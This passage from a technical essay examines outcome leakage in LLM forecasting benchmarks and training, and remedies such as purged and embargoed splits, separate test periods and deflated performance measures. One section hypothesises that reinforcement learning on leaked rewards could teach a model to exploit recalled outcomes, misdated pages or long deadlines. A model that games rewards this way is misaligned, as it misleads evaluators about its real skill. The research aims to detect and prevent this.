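Zhang and Stadie detected leakage in one case, GPT-5.5. They compared it with older OpenAI models whose forecasts, kept by ForecastBench, can't contain leakage because they were made before the questions resolved. GPT-5.5's advantage over these models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. In the earlier test, the drop was only 0.034 and not significant. That test probably understates the drop, because its comparison models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have been trained on the same outcomes.

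The detection relies on only 60 questions before the cutoff, and the same calculation gives jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. Leakage is the most likely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The jump method gives clearer results on programming problems, where other work had already documented contamination. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems published just before their own cutoffs than of those published just after. Neither showed a significant jump at any other date.

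### Why famous shocks leak most

The saving w(2 − w)(h − y)² is large when the outcome was surprising and the model learned much about it in pretraining. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage is concentrated in outcomes that surprised the crowd and were heavily covered in the training data. A common shock such as a pandemic or a financial crisis fits both descriptions, so the questions it affects, which carry the least independent information, are likely to be among those with the most leakage.

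Remembering one fact can improve a model's forecasts across a whole event cluster. Suppose a model remembers who won Arland's election but not what the central bank did. It can then forecast a rate cut at 0.90 if the opposition won or 0.50 if the government won, instead of 0.70 in both cases. Averaged over the two results, its expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. This reduction of 0.04 is 19 per cent of the score without the remembered result, and 0.19 is also the intraclass correlation ρ for these questions.

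The two numbers are equal for any shock that is equally likely to move the probability of Yes from q to q + d or to q − d. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), and knowing the shock lowers that score by d². The proportional reduction is d² / [q(1 − q)], which is the formula for ρ. A model that knows only the shock therefore lowers its expected Brier score by a share ρ on every question in the cluster, including obscure questions that no article mentioned.

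Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) provide direct evidence in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that models remember crisis years best. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown", and they measured recall as the total probability it gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The price had risen by as much as 318 per cent that day.

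Average recall of share prices peaked in 2020, at about 0.88. In a similar test on companies' capital spending, recall was much lower overall but peaked in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and in 2020, during the pandemic. Recall disappeared after the model's cutoff of December 2023. It stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 share-price queries about 2024.

The results from the planted documents only partly support the link with surprise. Zhang and Stadie sorted their questions by the clean copy's error. With 64 documents per question, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula predicted more inflation than this for the hardest fifth, but the model moved only about 16 per cent of the way to the truth on those questions, compared with about half on the easier ones. When they sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, inflation was no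 higher in the most uncertain third (0.053) than in the other two (0.068 each). A model seems to absorb shocking outcomes less easily from a given amount of text, though in the real world such outcomes also generate far more text.

### Does the memory reach the forecast?

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test whether Llama used what it remembered, Gao and colleagues asked it to judge 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They then checked whether its judgements predicted the next day's returns better on dates that it remembered. A one-step improvement in the judgement went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model had no recall and 0.30 points higher when it had full recall. An increase in recall of one standard deviation strengthened the link between judgement and return by about 32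 per cent. In a separate test that forecast capital spending from earnings calls, the same increase strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12 per cent.

Gao and colleagues found no significant effect of recall after the cutoff, as they expected. But recall hardly varied after the cutoff, so this check was unlikely to detect one. The dates the model recalls also tend to have major news, and headlines may predict returns better on those dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Llama's judgements still predicted returns in 2024, so its earlier success did not come from memory alone.

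A cleaner approach is to train models only on text from before the period being tested. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to judge 61,290 news headlines twice, first with a model whose data ended before the headline's year and then with the 2024 model, whose data covered the whole period. A one-standard-deviation increase in the signal predicted a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher with the earlier-cutoff models and 33.0 basis points higher with the 2024 model.

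Yan and colleagues also report a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points. They calculated it by subtracting the clean model's signal from the 2024 model's and estimating how well the difference predicted returns after controlling for the clean signal. The premium is highly significant, but some of it may not come from look-ahead. Even two clean models trained separately would make different mistakes, so each would add some information to the other. The raw difference of 4.7 basis points avoids this problem and suggests a smaller effect.

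Fake date tests check whether a model can ignore what it knows when told to. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models American interest rates, growth and inflation from a real date, such as May 2005, told them to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and had them forecast the figures a year ahead. A second version used the same figures but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts in both versions.

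None of the three open-weight models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed. They treat a failure only as a warning, because a model might react to the date itself without recalling anything. To check for this, they varied the date within a future period beyond the models' knowledge. The differences were mostly much smaller, so sensitivity to dates is unlikely to explain the whole result. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is at best an unreliable safeguard.

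Other studies found that models remembered past outcomes, but did not find a clear effect on their forecasts. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether American economic growth had exceeded 2 per cent in particular quarters. Six of seven modern models did better than a series of models that could not have seen the answers. But when the models read central-bank documents to help estimate current growth, any advantage from memory was too small to detect. The test covered only 50 quarters and could reliably detect only reductions in forecast error of about 9 to 13 per cent or more, so memory may still have helped by a smaller amount.

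Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four current models to predict which cancer trials would run to completion. The models could name the exact registry number of 43 to 69 per cent of past trials from the trial's design alone. They scored between 0.72 and 0.90 at ranking past trials, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but between 0.57 and 0.72 on 136 trials that finished after GPT-5.5's cutoff.

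A comparison between models gives some evidence against lost memory as the cause of that drop. Claude Opus 5.5 has a later cutoff than GPT-5.5, so memory should give it the biggest lead on trials that only it could have seen. Its lead there was as small as 0.01, compared with 0.24 on trials that neither could have seen. That last group had only 43 trials, nine of which stopped early, so Fezzi cannot rule out memory. Another possible explanation for the drop is that the newer trials were harder to predict.

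### Cutoffs, search results and questions that give the answer away

Researchers usually guard against leakage by testing a model on events after its stated training cutoff, but that date can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee a clean test. It may apply only to the main training data and not to examples of preferred answers that the developer collected later.

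Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it was not aware of one. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they met on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues cannot confirm that this was leakage, because newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit and the model may have guessed the date.

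A model's stated cutoff can also be later than its actual cutoff for some kinds of documents. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for Federal Reserve documents and found none from the last year before its stated cutoff. A test for a jump at the stated cutoff would use the wrong date for those documents.

Even a model that didn't learn an outcome in pretraining can find it through search. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles can appear next to new comments and headlines.

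Removing pages that mention later events does not fully solve this, because search engines also use later information to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page is old, the selection gives clues about what happened next. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a fixed collection of reliably dated articles with a simple word-matching method or an older ranking model, although this would probably return less useful results.

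Databases can leak outcomes in the same way when someone revises an entry. The cancer-trial registry first lists the planned number of patients and later replaces it with the actual number. A trial that stops early has usually enrolled fewer patients than planned. Fezzi found that ranking trials by the ratio of the two numbers alone scored 0.755, while ranking them by the planned number alone did no better than chance.

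The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine somebody asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 might include the question because it has resolved. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is in 2025 can deduce the answer is No. Similarly, if a question asks whether something will happen before 2036 and has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly Yes.

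Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a 2024 data set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 data set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10 per cent were trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.21 on such questions without using the pattern. If it spots the pattern and answers them all correctly, its average score improves by 0.008 over the whole 2024 data set and by 0.021 over the 2025 one. The 0.021 improvement is nearly as large as the training gain reported by Turtel and colleagues.

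The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes questions with distant deadlines, which are already scarce.

### When the leaked score is a reward

Leakage in a test misleads the tester about the model, but leakage in a reward also changes the model. Suppose the model answers the Arland question in four rollouts. In one, it recalls what the central bank did. In the other three, it works from the news summaries and forecasts 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the advantages are as follows:

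| Rollout | Forecast, Yes | Advantage, Yes | Forecast, No | Advantage, No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the outcome | 0.99 | +0.085 | 0.01 | +0.335 |
| Reasons from the news (two rollouts) | 0.70 | −0.005 | 0.70 | −0.155 |
| Reasons from the news | 0.60 | −0.075 | 0.60 | −0.025 |

The optimiser reinforces recall whichever way the event went and weakens all three forecasts based on evidence, including the one an ideal forecaster would have made in March. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the best probability given all the information the model has, which here includes the outcome.

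Adding independent events reduces the bias from a common shock, but it doesn't help with recall, which earns a reward on every event the model remembers. The reward also rises most steeply when the model has only begun to rely on its memory, because the saving w(2 − w)(h − y)² grows fastest when w is near zero.

A question may do more harm in training when the model recalls the outcome in only some rollouts than when it recalls it in all of them. If only some rollouts recall the outcome, training favours them over the ones that search for evidence and reason from it. If every rollout does, the rewards are nearly equal and the advantages are close to zero, so training on the question has almost no effect on the model.

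Gao and colleagues distinguish between how much a model remembers and how strongly its memory affects its forecasts. Reinforcement learning could strengthen that effect without adding any new memories. It could also teach the model to exploit the other leaks, by searching for pages with unreliable dates or by answering Yes whenever the deadline is far away.

None of these habits helps with real future events. A model that learned to be confident by recalling outcomes might stay confident when it has nothing to recall, and forecast 0.99 where the evidence supports 0.70. Its expected Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.21 expected from forecasting 0.70.

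This effect on training is still hypothetical, because no published experiment appears to compare a forecaster trained on leaked rewards with one trained on clean rewards. Zhang and Stadie showed with planted documents that leaked text improves scores on past questions, but they used no rewards.

The two copies that Zhang and Stadie trained would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train both with the same rewards on the 988 questions, then compare how much each searches and how well it forecasts later events.

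## Can purged and embargoed splits keep training and test data apart?

A forecasting question covers a stretch of time, so two questions can overlap even if they start and end on different days. Financial researchers have the same problem with share prices and have developed data splits that remove overlapping examples. These splits can stop training questions from revealing the answers to test questions, but they cannot make a test independent of the training data if one shock affects both.

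### Why random splits fail

In ordinary cross-validation, a tester shuffles the examples, splits them into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. This works if the examples are independent. But suppose each example asks whether a share price will rise over the next 20 trading days. Examples that start on Monday and Tuesday of the same week share 19 of those days. If the shuffle puts Monday's example in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set, the model's training reward already reflects price changes on 19 of the 20 days that determine the test answer.

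Scores can then look good even when there is nothing to predict. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) ran whole trading workflows on artificial data with no predictable returns. In a case study of volatility forecasts under these conditions, random cross-validation gave better reported performance than a test that kept the data in time order.

Forecasting questions overlap in the same way. Suppose 1,000 training questions have as-of dates spread evenly over 300 days, and each takes 60 days to resolve. A test question from the same period overlaps with about 360 of them on average. If it also belongs to an event cluster of 200 questions, a random split that holds out a tenth of the data for testing leaves about 180 of the cluster's questions in the training set.

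### Six questions from Arland

*Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (Lopez de Prado, 2018) describes the standard remedy. Each example has an interval, which for a forecasting question runs from the as-of date to resolution. Purging removes every training example whose interval overlaps that of a test example. An embargo then removes training examples that start shortly after the test interval ends.

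Suppose the test question is whether Arland's central bank will cut its rate, with an as-of date of 20 March and a resolution date of 11 June. The tester has six other questions to train on and sets a 14-day embargo, which ends on 25 June.

| Possible training question | As-of date | Resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will inflation fall below 3 per cent in January? | 5 January | 14 February | Kept |
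| Will the central bank's governor get a second term? | 10 February | 2 April | Purged: ends inside the test interval |
| Will Arland sign a trade treaty by August? | 1 March | 31 July | Purged: spans the whole test interval |
| Will the opposition win the election? | 20 April | 17 May | Purged: lies inside the test interval |
| Will the central bank cut its rate again in July? | 18 June | 9 July | Removed by the embargo |
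| Will the new finance minister raise the sales tax? | 1 September | 15 October | Kept |

The question about July doesn't overlap with the test question, but the word "again" reveals the June cut. In finance, the embargo addresses a subtler leak. Many market indicators change slowly, so their values just after a test period resemble their values during it. Lopez de Prado suggests that an embargo of about 1 per cent of the sample is often enough. These questions cover 283 days, so the embargo would last about three days and the July question would have stayed in the training set.

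The sales tax question passes both date rules because it starts 82 days after the test question resolves. But it mentions a new finance minister, and its news summaries would probably explain that the opposition won in May. A model trained on it could use the opposition's win to forecast the rate cut. A longer embargo would remove this question, but a question from December could mention the same minister.

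### Purging by event

The tester can remove the sales tax question by purging by event cluster as well as by date. To do this, the tester labels each question with the events that affect its outcome or that its prompt reveals, then removes any training question that shares a label with a test question. In the Arland example, the sales tax question shares the label "May election" with a test question, so only the January inflation question remains.

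Purging removes more training data when questions depend on several events. Suppose a tester has 10,000 questions spread evenly across 50 events and reserves 10 events for the test, which leaves 8,000 questions for training. If each of those also depends on one other event, chosen at random, about a fifth of them share an event with the test and must be removed. If each depends on three other events, about half must be removed. The tester also has to decide how far to follow indirect links. For example, an election affects the exchange rate, which also depends on the price of oil, which affects a dozen other countries. Following every link could remove the whole training set.

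Purging by event can prevent leakage or help test whether a model can cope with new shocks, but the second purpose requires removing more training questions. To prevent leakage, the tester needs to remove only questions that could reveal something unknown on the test question's as-of date. A question about an election that was over by then can stay, because any forecaster would know the result. To test the model on new shocks, the tester should remove that question too, because a bias the model learned from the election may still suit the test period and be mistaken for skill.

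### When training always comes first

Most forecasting projects train on earlier questions and test on later ones, which makes purging simpler. A question stays in the training set only if it resolved before the earliest as-of date in the test set. In the Arland example, this rule keeps only the inflation question for training, even without event labels. The questions about the governor and the treaty start before 20 March but resolve after it, and the other three start too late.

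Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, apply this rule to a model that predicts fund returns over the next 21 trading days. They retrain it every month, using only examples whose outcomes are observable by the close on the retraining day. They therefore leave examples that started in the last few weeks for a later month.

The original embargo removes training data from just after the test, and this arrangement has none there. Lopez de Prado's method needs no gap before the test, because the outcomes of questions that had already resolved were available when the test began. Time-ordered tests sometimes include one anyway. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026), a testing procedure for trading strategies, puts a gap immediately before each test window. One reason is that many indicators are calculated from earlier prices, so the first days of a test would otherwise draw on training data.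 Another is that a strategy may carry open positions across the boundary.

For a language model, a gap between the training and test data gives some protection against wrong dates, such as when a platform records a resolution several days late. The gap also gives temporary conditions time to fade, so the test depends less on the shocks that shaped the training outcomes.

### Walk-forward testing

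Walk-forward testing repeats a time-ordered split over successive periods. The tester trains on data up to the end of March and tests on April, then trains on data up to the end of April and tests on May, and so on. Lopez de Prado describes this as a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past, with each decision based only on earlier observations. Walk-forward testing is the most common kind of backtest in finance. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems built on language models and found that 50 reported time-ordered splits. Some of the other 30 may have used such splits without reporting them.

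Nikolopoulos proves that in walk-forward tests on unpredictable returns, trying more strategies inflates the best training score but not the winner's score on later data, provided that the later data played no part in choosing the winner.

A walk-forward test's main weakness is that it follows only one history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) argues that such a test checks a strategy in a single market situation, which makes overfitting easy. The models in the early tests also have little training data, so a poor early score may reflect either a hard period or an undertrained model.

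### Fifteen splits and five paths

Combinatorial purged cross-validation, also from Lopez de Prado, gets more tests out of the same history. The tester cuts the data into N consecutive blocks, holds out k of them for testing, trains on the rest after purging and an embargo, and repeats this for every possible choice of k blocks. The number of splits is

C(N, k) = N! / [k!(N − k)!].

Holding out two of six blocks at a time gives 15 splits. Each split tests two blocks, which makes 30 block tests, or five per block. The tester can therefore assemble five complete "paths" through the history, each with one set of forecasts for every block. In general, holding out k of N blocks gives (k/N) · C(N, k) paths.

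Each cell below shows which two blocks the tester withheld from the model that forecast the block at the top of the column.

| Path | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
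| 5 | 1, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |

A walk-forward test gives one overall score, while these paths give five, so the tester can see how much the score varies. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that a 2024 comparison found the combinatorial method better at limiting overfitting, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard.

### Are the paths separate histories?

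All five paths cover the same six blocks, so they contain the same elections, crashes and rate decisions. They differ only in which models made the forecasts, and those models are similar. For example, the two models that forecast block 1 in the first two paths share three of their four training blocks.

The extra paths may add little information. By the formula for correlated questions, if the scores of any two paths have a correlation of 0.9, five paths carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.09 independent ones. The spread between paths measures how sensitive the result is to the choice of training blocks, but not how different it would have been if the election had gone the other way. Rearranging the blocks also can't add a financial crisis to the data if no block contains one.

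Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, make a similar criticism of a closely related method, which always holds out half the blocks. They point out that reusing the same blocks in many test sets makes the results highly correlated, which distorts standard errors and significance tests. They also object that some arrangements break chronological order. Both criticisms also apply to the combinatorial purged method.

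Extra paths can be mistaken for extra evidence. In the finance paper *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation*, Nicolini, Gopalan and colleagues (2024) divided each price history into ten blocks and held out eight at a time, which gave 45 training runs and 36 paths. They purged and embargoed 21 days and noted that the paths might have "small intersections", but every path covers the same calendar days. They then used a standard significance test, which assumes independent observations, to compare the methods' risk-adjusted returns. If they treated each path as an observation, the test probably overstated the evidence.

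### What transfers to language models?

Purging a time-ordered split works much the same way for a language model as for a trading strategy, but the combinatorial method is much harder to carry over.

Its most obvious drawback is the computation it requires, because every split needs its own training run. The largest network that Nicolini and colleagues tested took about ten minutes to train on 20 years of daily data, so 45 runs would take less than eight hours. *AlphaBet*, by Ye and colleagues, trained a model with 106 billion parameters, and using six blocks with two held out would mean training it 15 times.

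Walk-forward testing can take less compute because one training run provides several tests. A trainer can go through the questions in date order, pause to test the model on the next period, and then continue training from the same weights. However, each test evaluates a model with a different amount of training.

No choice of splits can remove what a model learned about the test events in pretraining. All 15 copies of the model would start from the same pretrained weights, so the tester would still need events from after the knowledge cutoff or models pretrained only on older text.

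The combinatorial method also trains on later blocks and tests on earlier ones. This is less of a problem for a small model that receives only a table of returns, because it can learn little from 2020 data about which shares rose in a particular week of 2015. But a language model's prompts describe past events, so training on autumn questions can teach it who won the spring election. In the six-block example, only six of the 30 block tests use a model with no training data from a later block. Five of those six test block 6, so they all use the same outcomes.

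### A gap long enough for the shock to fade

An embargo works best when the dependence between periods fades quickly. Suppose the correlation between forecast errors on two questions halves for every 90 days between them. A gap of 14 days would still leave 90 per cent of the correlation, and reducing it to a tenth would take about 300 days. Some shocks don't fade steadily. A newly elected government may affect questions about taxes, treaties and appointments until the next election, four or five years later.

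Few trainers would have enough data to leave a 300-day gap. The training forecasts and tests in *AlphaBet* together cover 304 days, from August 2025 to May 2026. Six equal blocks of that period would each be about 51 days long, too short for a question that took 60 days to resolve.

Purging also changes which questions remain. Suppose as-of dates are spread evenly over the 212 days from August to February, and the test period starts on 1 March. Purging keeps a training question only if it resolves before the test period, or before the gap if there is one.

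| Time to resolution | Kept with no gap | Kept with a 30-day gap | Kept with a 90-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% | 83% | 54% |
| 30 days | 86% | 72% | 43% |
| 90 days | 58% | 43% | 15% |
| 150 days | 29% | 15% | 0% |

The surviving questions mostly have short horizons. They give a model less training in long-range forecasting, and Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short horizons may not carry over to longer ones. A trainer could partly correct this by giving the remaining long-horizon questions more weight, but each of them would then have more influence on the model.

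### Testing over disjoint periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, because a forecaster who bets on one shock is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. The periods need different as-of dates as well as different resolution dates. If three sets of questions about Arland resolve in June, July and August but all have an as-of date of 20 March, a model that assumes an opposition victory in May has a 50% chance of beating an honest forecaster on all three.

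The tester should separate the periods by starting each one only after the previous one's questions have resolved. If the shocks in each period are then independent, the gambling model's chance of winning all three falls to one in eight.

The rule for combining the results also matters. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* describes a test that a strategy passes if it does well enough in a majority of windows and has no catastrophic result in any of them. A majority rule alone would be no better than a single test at catching the gambling model, which has a one in two chance of winning at least two periods out of three.

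It is more useful for the tester to reject any model that loses by more than a set margin, such as 0.05, in any period. In the coin model, the forecaster who always answers 2/3 beats the honest one by 0.028 when the coin lands heads and loses by 0.083 when it lands tails. That forecaster therefore passes only when all three coins land heads, which happens one time in eight. With few questions per period, though, an honest model could also fail through bad luck.

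Separate test periods use up data quickly. Three test periods of 60 days, each with a 30-day gap before it, take 270 days. In the 304 days that *AlphaBet* covers, that would leave 34 days for training before the first test. Walk-forward testing eases the shortage because the tester can add each period to the training data once its test is over. Each test period must still be separated from the training data of the model being tested.

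### How close have published forecasters come?

No research group appears to have published a language-model forecaster trained with explicit purging and embargo. Some groups, including Turtel and colleagues in 2025 and Thinking Machines in its public recipe, have met the condition for purging without calling it that. For Mantic, purging would have removed every training question that overlapped with the test quarter.

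Ye and colleagues kept each event in only one of their training, validation and test sets. Their test period begins as soon as their training period ends, which leaves almost no room for an embargo. Their events are also narrower than shocks. Interest rate decisions in January and March would count as separate events even if the same rise in inflation caused both.

Ye and colleagues' validation set is less separate from the training data, because its events closed in January and February 2026, while the training period was still running. They used this set to choose the final checkpoint and the training settings. A checkpoint that had learned a bias suited to that winter would have scored well on the validation set and been more likely to be chosen. This doesn't leak any test outcomes, but it may have led them to choose a checkpoint that forecast the spring less well than another would have.

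*TEMPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model for backtesting, comes closest to purging by event. Its data include court cases, athletes' salaries and share prices. Automated checks confirmed that the training and evaluation data shared no court cases and no player's salary for the same year, and that their share-price periods did not overlap. These checks would not catch every common shock. For example, the salaries of two players who sign contracts in the same summer may both depend on the league's salary cap, but they count as separate examples.

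*TEMPO* also has a control set whose dates all fall on or after 1 February 2026, while all the training dates fall before 1 March 2025. The eleven-month gap works like an embargo, whether or not it was intended as one, but a government's term of office or a league's pay agreement can last longer.

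## Can deflated performance measures correct for picking the luckiest model?

A trainer might try four learning rates with three random seeds each, save eight checkpoints from every run, and keep whichever of the 96 models scores best on a set of test questions. Each scored model, checkpoint or setting is a trial. The winner's score reflects both skill and luck, so the winner will probably score worse on new questions. Financial researchers have the same problem when they backtest thousands of trading strategies, so they developed deflated measures, which lower the winner's score to account for the number of trials.

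### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose N models are equally good and their test scores differ only by chance. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best one lies on average about K(N) standard deviations above the mean, where

K(N) = (1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 20 trials, K = 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088 = 1.90. If the models are all equally good and the trials' Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, the luckiest model appears 0.0095 better than the average.

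| Independent trials | K(N) | Gain from luck, spread 0.005 | Gain from luck, spread 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.0095 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The spread matters more than the number of trials. Turtel and colleagues reported a total training gain of 0.025. With a spread of 0.005, a search would need about two million equally good models for luck to produce a gain that large, but with a spread of 0.010, about a hundred would be enough. Even choosing the better of two equal models yields a gain of 0.0028 at the smaller spread, more than the 0.002 by which Afifi and colleagues' model beat Claude Opus 4.5. These figures give a sense of how large a gain has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that either result came from selection.

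Repeated attempts also make significance tests less reliable. Koshiyama and Firoozye calculate that a researcher who makes ten independent attempts has a 40 per cent chance of passing a 5 per cent test at least once by luck. With 20 attempts, the chance is 64 per cent.

In practice, some of the spread between models comes from differences in skill, as was probably true of Levy's coin-toss runs. Choosing the best run then selects partly for skill, so subtracting K(N) times the whole spread corrects too much.

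### How a shared shock chooses the winner

When questions are independent, choosing the model with the best score tends to favour honest forecasters. Suppose 20 models should answer 1/2 to every question, but each answers 1/2 + δ, where δ is its own small bias. If half the questions resolve Yes, the bias worsens a model's Brier score by δ², so the least biased model scores best.

When the questions share a hidden coin toss and it lands heads, two thirds of them resolve Yes. A bias of δ towards Yes then improves the score by δ/3 − δ², so the model that leans furthest towards Yes wins. If the biases have a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of 20 is about 0.095. The winner appears 0.032 − 0.009 = 0.023 better than an unbiased forecaster, but over new tosses its bias makes it 0.009 worse on average. The trainer has picked one of the two most biased models, and adding more questions from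 the same toss would favour the same model.

A few models that gamble on the shock, as in the contest that Paleka and colleagues describe, are enough to spoil a search for the best model. If 18 of the 20 models are honest and the other two bet on heads and tails respectively, one of those two wins whichever way the shock goes.

### The Sharpe ratio and its deflated version

The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of a trading strategy's performance. It divides the average return, after subtracting the return on a risk-free asset, by the standard deviation of the returns:

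SR = mean excess return / standard deviation.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct this measure for the choice of the best trial and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. They first calculate the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V · K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. They then test the winner against SR₀ instead of zero:

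DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − s · SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²)].

T is the number of returns, such as one per trading day, and Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The skewness s is negative when a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses. The kurtosis k measures how often extreme returns occur, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both enlarge the denominator, so the same record counts as weaker evidence.

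The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) describes a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, whose returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It was the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, so the best ratio expected from luck alone is 0.707 × 2.53 = 1.79. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90. It would have been 0.94 with normal returns, and more than 0.9999 if the strategy had been the only trial.

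The 0.90 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.79 would produce a record at least this good about 10 per cent of the time. The blog post instead interprets it as a 90 per cent chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this kind of reading among five common errors, because it confuses a p-value with the probability that an investment works. That probability also depends on what share of such strategies work.

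The test is so strict that a model with modest but real skill may well fail it. To reach 0.95, the winner must exceed the expected best score by another 1.645 standard errors. The best of 20 independent trials with no skill and normal errors must therefore lie about 3.55 standard errors above zero, which happens only 0.4 per cent of the time.

### From trading days to event clusters

A natural way to apply the test to forecasting is to replace each daily return with the improvement in Brier score over a reference forecaster, such as the same model before training, averaged over the questions in one event cluster. The number of clusters then replaces the number of trading days.

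Suppose a trainer tries 20 models whose average scores have a standard deviation of 0.005. The best one improves on the untrained model by an average of 0.020 over 200 event clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between clusters. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.020 / 0.15 = 0.133, and the standard error of the improvement is 0.15 / √200 = 0.0106. If it were the only trial, the test would give 0.97. Subtracting the 0.0095 that luck is expected to contribute leaves an improvement of 0.0105, about one standard error, and the deflated figure is 0.84.

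Counting questions instead of clusters would undo this correction. If each cluster has ten questions and improvements within a cluster correlate at 0.3, treating the 2,000 questions as independent shrinks the standard error to 0.0055. The deflated figure then rises from 0.84 to 0.97, and the model seems to pass even after an allowance for 20 trials.

The correction for skewness matters most when a model improves by becoming more confident. Suppose the reference gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.85, the trained model gives 0.95, and the true probability is 0.95. The trained model gains 0.020 on each event that happens and loses 0.180 on each one that doesn't, so one loss cancels nine gains. The skewness is about −4.1 and the kurtosis about 18. With an average gain of 0.010 per event and a single trial, the test gives 0.94, compared with 0.99 if returns are assumed to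 be normal.

### Luck that every trial shares

The threshold is calculated from the spread of scores between trials, so it can allow only for luck that differs between them. In the example of 20 models with different biases, the shared coin toss spreads their scores by about 0.017. This puts the threshold at about 0.032, above the winner's apparent gain of 0.023. Deflation works here because the record also includes the models that leaned the wrong way.

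Checkpoints trained on the same few months are likely to be biased in the same direction. Suppose the toss lands heads and training teaches all 20 checkpoints to answer 2/3. Each then scores 0.028 better than an honest forecaster on other questions from the same toss. Their scores are identical, so V and the threshold are both zero. A tester who mistakes 1,000 of these questions for independent events gets a deflated figure of almost exactly 1.

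If all the questions depend on one event, a tester who recognises this has only one cluster and cannot run the test. Protection against a common shock therefore comes from identifying the event clusters correctly. The number of trials adds no protection when the trials share the same bias.

### How many trials were there?

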